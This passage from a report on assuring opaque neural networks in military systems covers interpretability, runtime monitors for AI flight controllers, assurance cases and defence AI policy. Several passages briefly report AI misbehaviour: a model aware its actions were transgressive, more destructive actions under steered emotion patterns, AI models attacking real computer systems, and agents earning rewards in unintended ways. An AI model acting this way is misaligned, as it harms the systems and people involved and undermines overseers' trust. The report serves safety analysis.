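Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. In one method, engineers run the drone's classifier on 200 pictures with tracks in the snow and 200 without, and average the activations of a middle layer for each group. The difference between the averages is a pattern associated with tracks. They then subtract this pattern while the classifier processes a new picture. If the "military truck" score drops from 4.0 to 0.5, the pattern contributed to the label. The pattern may also represent open fields if most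 of the pictures with tracks show fields, so the two groups need to match in everything except tracks.

Most current work of this kind concerns language models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that uses average slopes to translate a middle layer's activations into concepts. Some positions in the text produced very noisy slopes that distorted the average. An improved version sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the bad ones. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

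Researchers originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, which would have come closest to the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for a weapon trigger. Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned to solving specific problems instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic in the past year, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

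Developers already use these methods when they assess a model before release. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for two language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model was aware that some of its actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests alone might have missed this evidence of a problem. Release decisions also depend on much else. For example, Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because its capabilities had increased so much.

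The methods used on that model also need checking. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of them, describes a second model trained to put activations into words, and warns that the second model may make things up. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave more weight to concepts that came up repeatedly. In another experiment, the model took more destructive actions when they strengthened patterns associated with positive emotions, and fewer when they strengthened negative ones. Few people would have guessed this result, which is a good reason to intervene in a network and measure the effect rather than rely on the name researchers have given a pattern.

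### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Unreliable explanations can still help engineers find faults. If nine heat maps out of ten lead nowhere but the tenth points to the tracks, the engineers can confirm the fault by changing the picture, then add it to the hazard list with a remedy and a test.

An investigator can use the same method after an attack on a farmer's lorry. With the original frame and the same version of the classifier, they can remove the tracks, the tarpaulin and the shadow one at a time and see which removal changes the label. This can provide part of the explanation missing from records of human decisions. Lindsey's team has already helped investigate cases in which AI models attacked real computer systems, where an important question was which features of the situation had led the model to act as it did.

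Ruling out a fault is much harder. Suppose engineers examine heat maps for 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and find no sign that the label depends on tracks. If the maps always revealed such a dependence, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one picture in 1,000. If the maps revealed it only half the time, the limit would double to one in 500. The engineers don't know how often the maps reveal it because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges, nobody has correct maps to compare them with.

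Explanations may also get worse in the conditions where engineers most need them. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who run a data science centre at the Dutch defence ministry, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that explainability in target recognition often degrades when the data change. They give no measurements, but a method that engineers have checked only on summer pictures needs checking again on pictures with snow.

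The engineers can therefore use explanations to add "label depends on tracks in snow" to the hazard list, and follow-up tests to measure how far retraining has reduced that dependence. But they can't close the broader hazard, "label depends on something other than the vehicle", just because a set of heat maps highlights only the vehicle.

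## Can the rest of the system keep an opaque component safe?

An engineer who cannot rule out a fault in a neural network can still try to make the fault harmless by building the rest of the system to catch dangerous commands before they do damage. This is the strongest engineering response to opacity because it would work even if nobody ever learned to interpret the network's weights.

The idea has already saved human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up the nose and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 75 percent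 of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots. The system contains no machine learning, and its response does not depend on why the pilot is diving, so engineers can put a neural network in the pilot's place.

### Four parts and a switch

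A runtime monitor is a simpler, checkable part that watches an AI component in operation and overrides it at a set limit. The usual design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft.
2. A backup controller can carry out one simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
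3. A boundary marks the last point at which the backup can still prevent harm.
4. A switching rule passes on the untrusted controller's commands inside the boundary and hands control to the backup before the aircraft crosses it.

The boundary has to lie some distance inside the limit it protects. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

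### Keeping an aircraft above 1,000 metres

Suppose a neural network flies an uncrewed aircraft that must stay above 1,000 metres. The backup takes 2 seconds to level the wings, during which the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate. It then pulls up at about 3 g, which slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. If the aircraft is descending at v metres per second, it loses

height lost = 2v + v²/40

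before it stops descending. At 100 metres per second that is 200 + 250 = 450 metres. The engineers add 50 metres for errors, so the backup must take over at 1,500 metres. At 200 metres per second it must take over at 2,450.

All the monitor's inputs come from outside the network. It needs the altitude and descent rate, and a more realistic version also needs the bank angle and airspeed, which affect how long the recovery takes and how hard the aircraft can pull up.

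The monitor calculates ten times a second where the network's next command would put the aircraft and whether the backup could still recover from there. Say the aircraft is at 1,512 metres and descending at 100 metres per second. A tenth of a second later it will be at about 1,502 metres. If the network holds the descent rate steady, a recovery needs 500 metres including the margin, and the monitor passes the command on. If the network pushes the nose down and the descent rate rises to 101 metres per second, a recovery needs 507 metres, and the backup takes over.

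This rule works for any network because the aircraft starts at a height from which the backup can recover, and the monitor accepts a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over while it can still recover. The aircraft therefore stays above 1,000 metres whatever the network commands, provided the sensors, the formula and the backup are right. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating this argument, which avoids one of the worst difficulties of checking a learned component directly.

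*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a system can stay safe even if its backup is opaque and unverified, as long as it checks the backup's behaviour while running. In the paper's simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

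### Who checks the checker?

Hobbs and colleagues ask this question about their own method. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added checks on the incoming data and prevented the system from activating when a part it depends on has failed. A monitor also adds cost, components that can break and openings for a cyberattack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, and say that engineers who use one still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

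False alarms can also defeat a monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

### Second sensors, fences, clocks and defaults

Engineers can add other protections that do not depend on understanding the network. A second sensor can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if the two fail at different times. Suppose one vehicle classifier uses an ordinary camera and another uses infrared, and each gets 1% of pictures wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in one picture in 10,000. But if a tenth of the pictures show snow and all the mistakes occur in those, each classifier is wrong in 10% of the snowy pictures. Both are then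 wrong in one picture in 1,000 overall, even if nothing else links their mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often share faults, and favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor over copies of the same one.

A geofence limits where a system may go. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a test in which a script ordered a flying drone to a point 30 metres outside its fence. The control server rejected the order, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. A timer can similarly end an armed drone's permission to fire after 20 minutes, when the traffic below has had little time to change.

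An enemy can attack these limits too. Fake satellite navigation signals could make a drone outside its fence appear to be inside. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a flight test with a preset minimum and maximum altitude, but the test plan excludes adversaries. An army would need a second way to measure the drone's position, such as comparing the ground below with a map.

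The system also needs a safe default for when nobody makes a decision. Assaad and Hepworth's hypothetical command system takes no further action in that case. A small drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so engineers may have it circle safely. For some functions, doing nothing is dangerous. For example, a ship's missile-defence gun that waits for a decision may let a missile through.

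### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, in a DARPA air-combat programme. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) describes the flights. By September 2023 the programme had completed 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. In mock dogfights that month, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to the US Air Force.

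TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says engineers reprogrammed the AI agents almost daily. They could do this because the protections around the agents did not depend on how the agents worked. Software "safety trips" enforced flight limits and helped prevent collisions. Breaking Defense (2023) explains that a specially trained pilot in the back seat could shut off the AI at any time and return the jet to its normal controls. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team did not change the trips while "completely unproven robots" flew the aircraft. Gray said every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

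The agents broke none of the training rules, which set out safety and ethical norms for pilots, but this is weak evidence about the agents themselves. By the formula for tests without a failure, 21 flights without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 13% of flights, and even that figure assumes the software never changed. The trips and the pilot were the main reasons to consider the flights safe.

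The arrangement let the Air Force fly the agents before anyone could certify them. The commandant of its test pilot school, James Valpiani, said at the time that there was no civil or military route for certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* considers runtime monitoring the most likely route in the near term, and the standards body ASTM already has a standard for it. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, neither a monitor nor the thirty-second delay on the armed drone removes the need for code analysis if a failure could kill someone.

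In September 2024 the X-62A tested a monitor much like the one in the 1,000-metre example. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, and in other tests added a geofence and limits on g-force. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor tracked the aircraft's position, altitude, three angles of orientation, roll rate and g-force. Its backup was a level turn away from the fence. Instead of switching abruptly, it blended the pilot's commands with the backup's:

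backup's share of control = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin and β is a constant the engineers choose. The share is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches 100% when the margin is gone. When there were several limits, the monitor used the smallest margin.

The altitude limits and the fence held in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on that simplified model, which also ignores wind. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they suggest further limits to prevent this, since a monitor can enforce only the limits that engineers have thought to give it.

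Since then the Air Force has given the AI more to do. *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (The Aviationist, 2025) reported plans to add radar and other sensors for more complex tests. In February 2026 The Aviationist (2026) described tests of missile-evasion AI, with pilots aboard who could disengage it. In April, AI agents used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). That month engineers also flew another supplier's agent and tested improved rules for keeping the aircraft within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the operational fleet under human supervision.

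During an intercept, a monitor can keep the X-62A above its minimum altitude and at a safe distance from the other aircraft, but it cannot determine from height and distance whose aircraft that is.

### No instrument for "civilian"

Suppose the army wants a monitor for a drone that fires at whatever its classifier labels a military truck. The classifier is the untrusted part, and the backup is not to fire. The problem is the boundary, because no instrument measures "civilian" the way an altimeter measures "too low". The monitor would have to identify the vehicle, which is the job the army trained the classifier to do. If engineers had a simple, verified program for this, they could use it instead of the classifier. If they used a second neural network, they would need a way to check that one too. *Certified Control* (2021) states the general condition that engineers can rely on a monitor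 only if its check is enough to ensure safety.

*Synergistic Simplex* extends the backup design from control to perception. This can help a self-driving car, because a separate sensor can detect something solid ahead, and the car should brake whether it is a child or a rubbish bin. Detecting a solid object is not enough for a weapon, which has to distinguish between two solid objects of about the same size.

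A monitor can sometimes use a measurable quantity in place of identity. The close-in guns that Wood describes choose targets mainly by speed and heading. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so a monitor that blocked fire at anything slower than 400 metres per second would protect it without identifying it. The rule would also protect a slow cruise missile. Speed and heading cannot be used to tell a farmer's lorry from an army lorry on the same road. A coded radio reply can show that a vehicle is friendly, but a vehicle that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile.

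A geofence can reduce the harm from wrong labels without correcting any of them. If the classifier mistakes 3% of civilian lorries for military trucks, it makes about six such mistakes a day on a road with 200 civilian lorries a day, but only one about every 17 days on a road with two a day. The reduction lasts only until the traffic changes, which can happen overnight if refugees start using the road.

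Engineers can sometimes measure whether a system has crossed a safety limit even when the limit is hard to write down. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to learn when a test pilot should abandon a manoeuvre. Its alerts carry a statistical assurance, which is weaker than the altitude monitor's guarantee and holds only if real flights resemble the simulated ones. Engineers can check these alerts against flight records. Targeting decisions may be harder to check, because there may be no reliable record of who was inside a lorry that a drone destroyed.

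### Which military functions can engineers contain?

Engineers can contain a function to the extent that they can measure the approach of harm and have a safe action ready in time.

| Function | What a monitor can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | Height, speed, g-force, distance to other aircraft | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Driving a supply vehicle | Position, speed, distance to solid objects | Whether the road is mined |
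| Shooting down missiles | Speed, heading and range | Harmless objects that move like missiles |
| Attacking vehicles | Place, time and number of shots | Whether the vehicle is military |
| Advising a commander | Missing or outdated data | Whether the advice is right |

How dramatic a task looks is a poor guide to whether engineers can contain a neural network's errors. A monitor can protect against a crash when a network flies a dogfight at 1,200 miles an hour, but not against a network mislabelling a parked lorry, even though the two networks may be equally opaque.

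An armed drone performs both kinds of task, flying and choosing targets. Ten thousand hours of flight within its limits would be good evidence that it will not crash into a village, but no evidence that it will attack the right vehicle. For the choice of target, engineers still have to rely on tests of the classifier, limits on where and when the drone may fire, and usually a person who must approve the attack.

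## What do the proposed new approaches add?

When no monitor can tell a farmer's lorry from an army lorry, the army must use other evidence to decide whether to trust the drone's classifier, and must keep the limits of that evidence in mind for as long as it flies the drone. Safety researchers, aviation regulators and defence ministries have published methods and rules for this. Much of what they ask for is ordinary engineering. Some of it treats data the way engineers used to treat code, and a small part has no counterpart in the older standards.

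### An argument for one classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The format is older than modern machine learning. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write such arguments, and its defence ministry has long required them for military equipment. MIL-STD-882E gives engineers tasks to complete, while an assurance case requires them to explain why the completed tasks show that the system is acceptably safe.

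Researchers at the University of York adapted the format to learned components in 2021. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a written part of the argument. In 2022 the York group added SACE, which covers the whole system and its surroundings. Engineers using SACE work out where the system will operate, what could go wrong there and how it will stay safe, including when it leaves its operating envelope. This analysis produces the safety requirements that they then apply to the model using AMLAS.

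For the drone that advises a commander, the argument might start with the error rate the army will tolerate, say one uncaught wrong label for every 1,000 civilian lorries. If trials suggest that the commander catches nine wrong labels in ten, the classifier can mislabel one civilian lorry in 100 and still meet that limit. The claim is then that on the valley roads, in daylight, from April to October, the classifier labels fewer than 1% of civilian lorries as military trucks.

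AMLAS groups the requirements for the data under four headings, which the engineers could fill in like this:

- **Relevance:** the pictures come from the drone's own type of camera, at the heights where it will fly.
- **Completeness:** they include every type of lorry and road surface in the valley, and old army lorries that farmers have bought.
- **Accuracy:** two people label each picture separately, and a third settles disagreements.
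- **Balance:** military and civilian lorries appear equally often on dirt and on tarmac.

A separate team then tests the classifier on 3,000 independently chosen civilian lorries, using pictures it has kept from the developers. The classifier labels 18 of them (0.6%) as military trucks. The upper limit on this error rate at 95% confidence is about 0.9%, just within the claimed limit.

The remaining doubt concerns lorries unlike any in the test. If these make up 2% of the traffic and the classifier gets all of them wrong, the worst-case error rate is 0.98 × 0.9% + 2%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the claimed limit of 1%. To keep the claim, the engineers would have to show that such lorries make up no more than about 0.1% of the traffic, which they probably can't do. They can instead narrow the claim to roads with predictable traffic, ask the commander to check more labels by other means,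 or tell the official who accepts the risk that the 1% figure holds only for familiar lorries.

Writing the case has not improved the classifier, but it has shown the official which premise is weakest. The official could not have learned this from a test result of 0.6% alone. The balance requirement can also prevent a fault, but only for backgrounds that somebody thought to balance. When the training pictures are balanced, relying on the dirt does little to improve the classifier's accuracy.

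An assurance case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. People could easily make the same assumption about a classifier with a 97% test score. Having someone outside the project challenge the argument reduces this danger, but a reviewer who cannot see why the classifier produces its labels can challenge less of it.

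### Civil aviation replaces code coverage with data coverage

Tracing requirements to code and measuring code coverage reveal little about a learned component, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" for such components, most fully in a 2024 guidance paper. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it has never seen.

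The traditional process stays in place around the model. Engineers draw this process as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W.

For the drone, engineers would first describe the operating envelope as a set of measurable conditions. Five bands of height, four kinds of light, three road surfaces and ten types of vehicle give 600 combinations. They would then check that the training and test pictures cover the combinations that matter. A photograph of an empty field could exercise all of the classifier's code but covers none of the 600. Data coverage is therefore far more informative than code coverage, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Adding three yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, smoke and camouflage nets, raises it to 4,800. The check also can't reveal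 missing data for a condition that engineers left off the list.

EASA would have engineers verify the model twice, once after training and once after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can change the model's output because engineers may save memory by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. If the original model scored a lorry 2.1 as a military truck and 2.0 as a civilian one, rounding the weights could change the label.

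Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still in draft in November 2025, when EASA released more detailed guidance for public comment. Both are meant for civil aviation, so an air force would have to adopt them before they affected a military drone. They do offer a possible route to certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems, which the commandant of the US Air Force's test pilot school found missing when the X-62A flew.

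### Why these methods cover only some models

AMLAS and the planned first edition of ARP6983 cover supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers and freeze it before use. EASA's guidance also covers unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data. All three suit the drone's classifier well.

An air-combat agent that learns by trial and error is poorly suited to methods that check training data beforehand. Its own manoeuvres determine which situations it meets in training, so engineers have no fixed set of labelled examples to check for completeness and balance. They would have to examine the simulator and the scoring rule that rewards the agent, and an agent can earn a high score in ways nobody intended.

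If a model keeps learning in service, engineers have to make the safety case again each time its weights change, which for the classifier could be after every flight. The method is even harder to apply to language models, because users can ask them almost anything and nobody collected their training text for the army's task.

### What the Pentagon requires for an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is binding on the American armed forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

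An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon is designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask for further input if it cannot. They must also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

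Before fielding, they check that testing has covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review must be complete. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way soldiers use the weapon, and the directive gives this responsibility to the service that owns the weapon. For weapons, this fills the gap that Assaad and Hepworth's twelve assignments leave after deployment.

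A new version must go through the whole approval procedure again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that the old approval no longer covers them. Retraining the classifier on two hundred pictures of buses changes the weights, but officials would have to judge whether it changes the algorithm "substantially". Even if it does not, the service must test that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

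How much of this applies to the drone depends on its job:

| Use of the classifier | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| An unarmed drone labels vehicles for a commander's map | Outside the directive |
| An armed drone attacks only the vehicle an operator has picked | Testing and legal review, but no senior approval |
| An armed drone fires at anything scored 95% or more as a military truck | Testing, legal review and both senior approvals |
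| The same drone, with thirty seconds for an operator to cancel | The same, because it still selects the target itself |

A commander cannot avoid the senior approvals by telling the drone to attack "military trucks". Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but naming a type of vehicle doesn't count as a selection. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defences against incoming objects, including automatic guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

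The first row is the most troublesome because a wrong label on the map can get the farmer killed just as a wrong shot can, yet the advisory system is subject to none of the directive's checks on autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. If they widen to cover software that only recommends a target, officials will have far more systems to review and might review each one less carefully.

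The U.S. Department of Defense directive is demanding but vague about opacity. It calls for technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read strictly, this would exclude the drone's classifier, since even its developers cannot explain why it assigned a particular label. But the requirement is for "appropriate" technologies of this sort, so officials are free to accept a record of the training data and test results. The directive's best-known rule, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is similarly vague. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no single level that fits every case.

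The directive also does not set an acceptable error rate. It requires the research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For the AI, officials must write testable requirements that implement the Pentagon's ethical principles, but a principle that AI must be reliable does not help a tester decide how many school buses the classifier may mislabel. The directive refers engineers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety, so engineers working on an autonomous weapon still face the unsolved problem of how to analyse a neural network's code.

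These duties come from the January 2023 text. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons and Reed (2026), would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, where a defense secretary could not change them alone. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has since approved rules on the subject. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes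 this fast, but a programme that takes five years to build a weapon could face several sets of rules before fielding it.

### A catalogue of methods for testers

The directive requires the services to test but does not explain how. Testers can turn to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory. It sorts the specific difficulties into 13 groups, including "black box components", and matches them with 29 methods. It warns that opaque software or AI makes performance in untested situations unknown.

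Many of the guidebook's methods are established ones, such as simulation, formal verification and keeping critical code separate from the rest. It also lists assurance cases, runtime monitors, adversarial testing, automated searches for the conditions in which a system's behaviour changes sharply, and testing that continues after the military has accepted the system. Finally, it proposes certifying a system one task at a time. An army could certify the drone for following roads long before certifying it for choosing targets, which suits a machine that is much safer at one of these tasks than the other.

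According to the guidebook, when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. A rifleman can hold fire when something looks wrong, but the people who build and test an autonomous drone have to anticipate doubtful cases months earlier, because no user will be in control to catch one they miss.

The guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover the advisory classifier either. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is also only guidance.

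### Names and handovers in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have written rules for military AI in general, so both cover the classifier when it only gives advice.

The British rules, JSP 936, date from November 2024. They require the Ministry of Defence's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how they apply the rules. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. This adds the ethical questions that Assaad and Hepworth left out, so somebody can be asked whether the army should build a system before anybody asks how well it works.

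The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) puts one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, in charge of an AI capability at each point in its life. The role passes to another official when, for example, the capability moves from acquisition into service. Each handover must be documented, and beforehand the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to the successor. The officer remains accountable even when delegating work down the chain of command.

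Under the Australian settings, the officer who extended the drone's use into winter without new tests should have received a file with the job showing that testers had used only summer pictures. The officer could still have made the same bad decision, but could not plausibly have claimed afterwards not to have known. The officer is also responsible for choosing a suitable arrangement for human control and for ensuring that users are trained to a standard that matches the risk.

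For weapons, Australian staff must seek legal advice as early as possible to find out whether and when a formal legal review is needed. All AI, even the most advanced general models, needs controls at every stage, including testing and reviews after incidents. Australia's signals intelligence agency follows its own framework.

Two phrases in the settings weaken them where opacity matters most. The relationship between a system's inputs and outputs must be "traceable", which could mean that engineers can follow a picture through the network to its label, or only that a log records which picture produced which label. A neural network easily meets the second, weaker requirement. Designers must also make it possible to detect and correct unintended harm "where it can be reasonably anticipated". A fault like the dependence on tracks in snow is hard to anticipate because the model is opaque, so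 a supplier might argue that the duty did not cover it. That argument gets weaker as researchers publish more cases of networks relying on the background.

### What experts from rival countries agreed on

In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts finished 22 practices for testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the American think tank CNAS, describes the talks as a "track 2" dialogue, meaning that the participants did not negotiate on behalf of governments. The practices are therefore not binding, but they show that specialists from countries that might fight one another can agree on a good deal of detail.

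The practices cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. Most of the full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, would be familiar to any test engineer. It recommends planning tests from the start, testing the whole system as well as its parts, and including the operators. The practice on redeployment is stricter than usual. Testing should take place before a system is first deployed, afterwards, and before every move to a different operational environment, until the system is retired. If the army moved the drone from the valley to the coast, it would test the classifier again even though the model was unchanged. That could mean collecting thousands more pictures on a coast where the war may already have started. The practices allow later tests to be narrower than the first, and allow artificial data when real data are scarce.

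Another practice deals directly with opacity: testers should choose their methods according to how well people can interpret the system's algorithms and components. Porter and colleagues argued for much the same. MIL-STD-882E has no such rule and sets the level of rigor without regard to opacity. But the experts do not specify how much extra testing an opaque component needs.

Some targets look very hard to meet. Developers of critical decision-support and weapon-control systems that use generative AI should keep errors within "negligible limits", which they must specify and test. If "negligible" meant one error in a million, testers would need millions of trials without a failure.

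The least familiar practices concern relations between states. Governments should consider common standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI, including whether some investigations should extend beyond the country that owns the system. They should also consider publishing the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test. Engineers in one country cannot make these arrangements themselves but could benefit from them, since an army that learns how another army's classifier failed can look for the same fault in its own. Governments will be reluctant to share accident reports, because a good report also shows adversaries how to fool the system.

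GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, published nine months later, makes the broader proposal of "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, throughout its lifecycle, and into the institutions that use it. Safety engineering similarly tries to remove hazards in the design before resorting to warnings. GC REAIM extends this method to cover legal and moral duties and the armed force that uses the machine.

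The commission also proposes red lines on the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. A red line rules out a use in advance, whatever the test results, whereas a safety process can reject a system only after somebody has proposed it and engineers have assessed it. A red line is sensible where one error could be catastrophic and no realistic number of trials could rule that error out. It would be a poor rule for the drone on a road with two lorries a day, where engineers can gather evidence and limit the harm.

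### Carried over, adapted and new

| Proposal | Carried over | Adapted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS and SACE | The safety argument | Safety requirements for data | An explicit argument about how a trained model behaves on unseen cases |
| Learning assurance and ARP6983 | Certification from requirements to tests | Coverage of conditions in place of coverage of code | A verified training process |
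| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Testing, legal review, MIL-STD-882E | Monitoring of data and use | Two senior approvals for weapons that select targets |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2025 guidebook | Simulation, separation of critical code | Continuous and adversarial testing | Little; it collects methods |
| JSP 936 | Risk-based approval | Ethical risk assessment | A senior officer for responsible AI |
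| Australian Department of Defence | Written acceptance of risk | Handover of an AI system's known limits | Little |
| *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* | Tests of the whole system and its users | Retesting for each new environment | Shared standards for investigating incidents |
| GC REAIM | Safety considered from the first design | Legal and ethical duties treated the same way | Red lines for nuclear decisions |

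Most of the technical value is in the middle column. The new items mainly concern who makes decisions and what governments tell one another, and none of them makes a neural network easier to understand.

There is no direct evidence that any of these proposals reduces failures. Getting it would require comparing systems built under a proposal with similar systems built without it, and armed forces rarely publish the figures needed. After the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

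Some parts of the proposed approaches have better evidence behind them. Shaya's radar experiments showed that an independent test set from new places can expose a serious fault, and the X-62A's monitor kept the aircraft within its altitude limits in flight. But an army could use such a test set or monitor without writing an assurance case or appointing a new officer, so neither result shows what the other parts contribute.

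An army could use its own records to check its assurance cases, without needing to understand how the networks work. Each case states an upper limit on a classifier's error rate, and patrols later find out what some of the labelled vehicles really were. If twenty classifiers each have a limit stated with 95% confidence, at most about one should exceed its limit. If six do, the stated confidence is too high.

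## Can trained operators make up for opacity?

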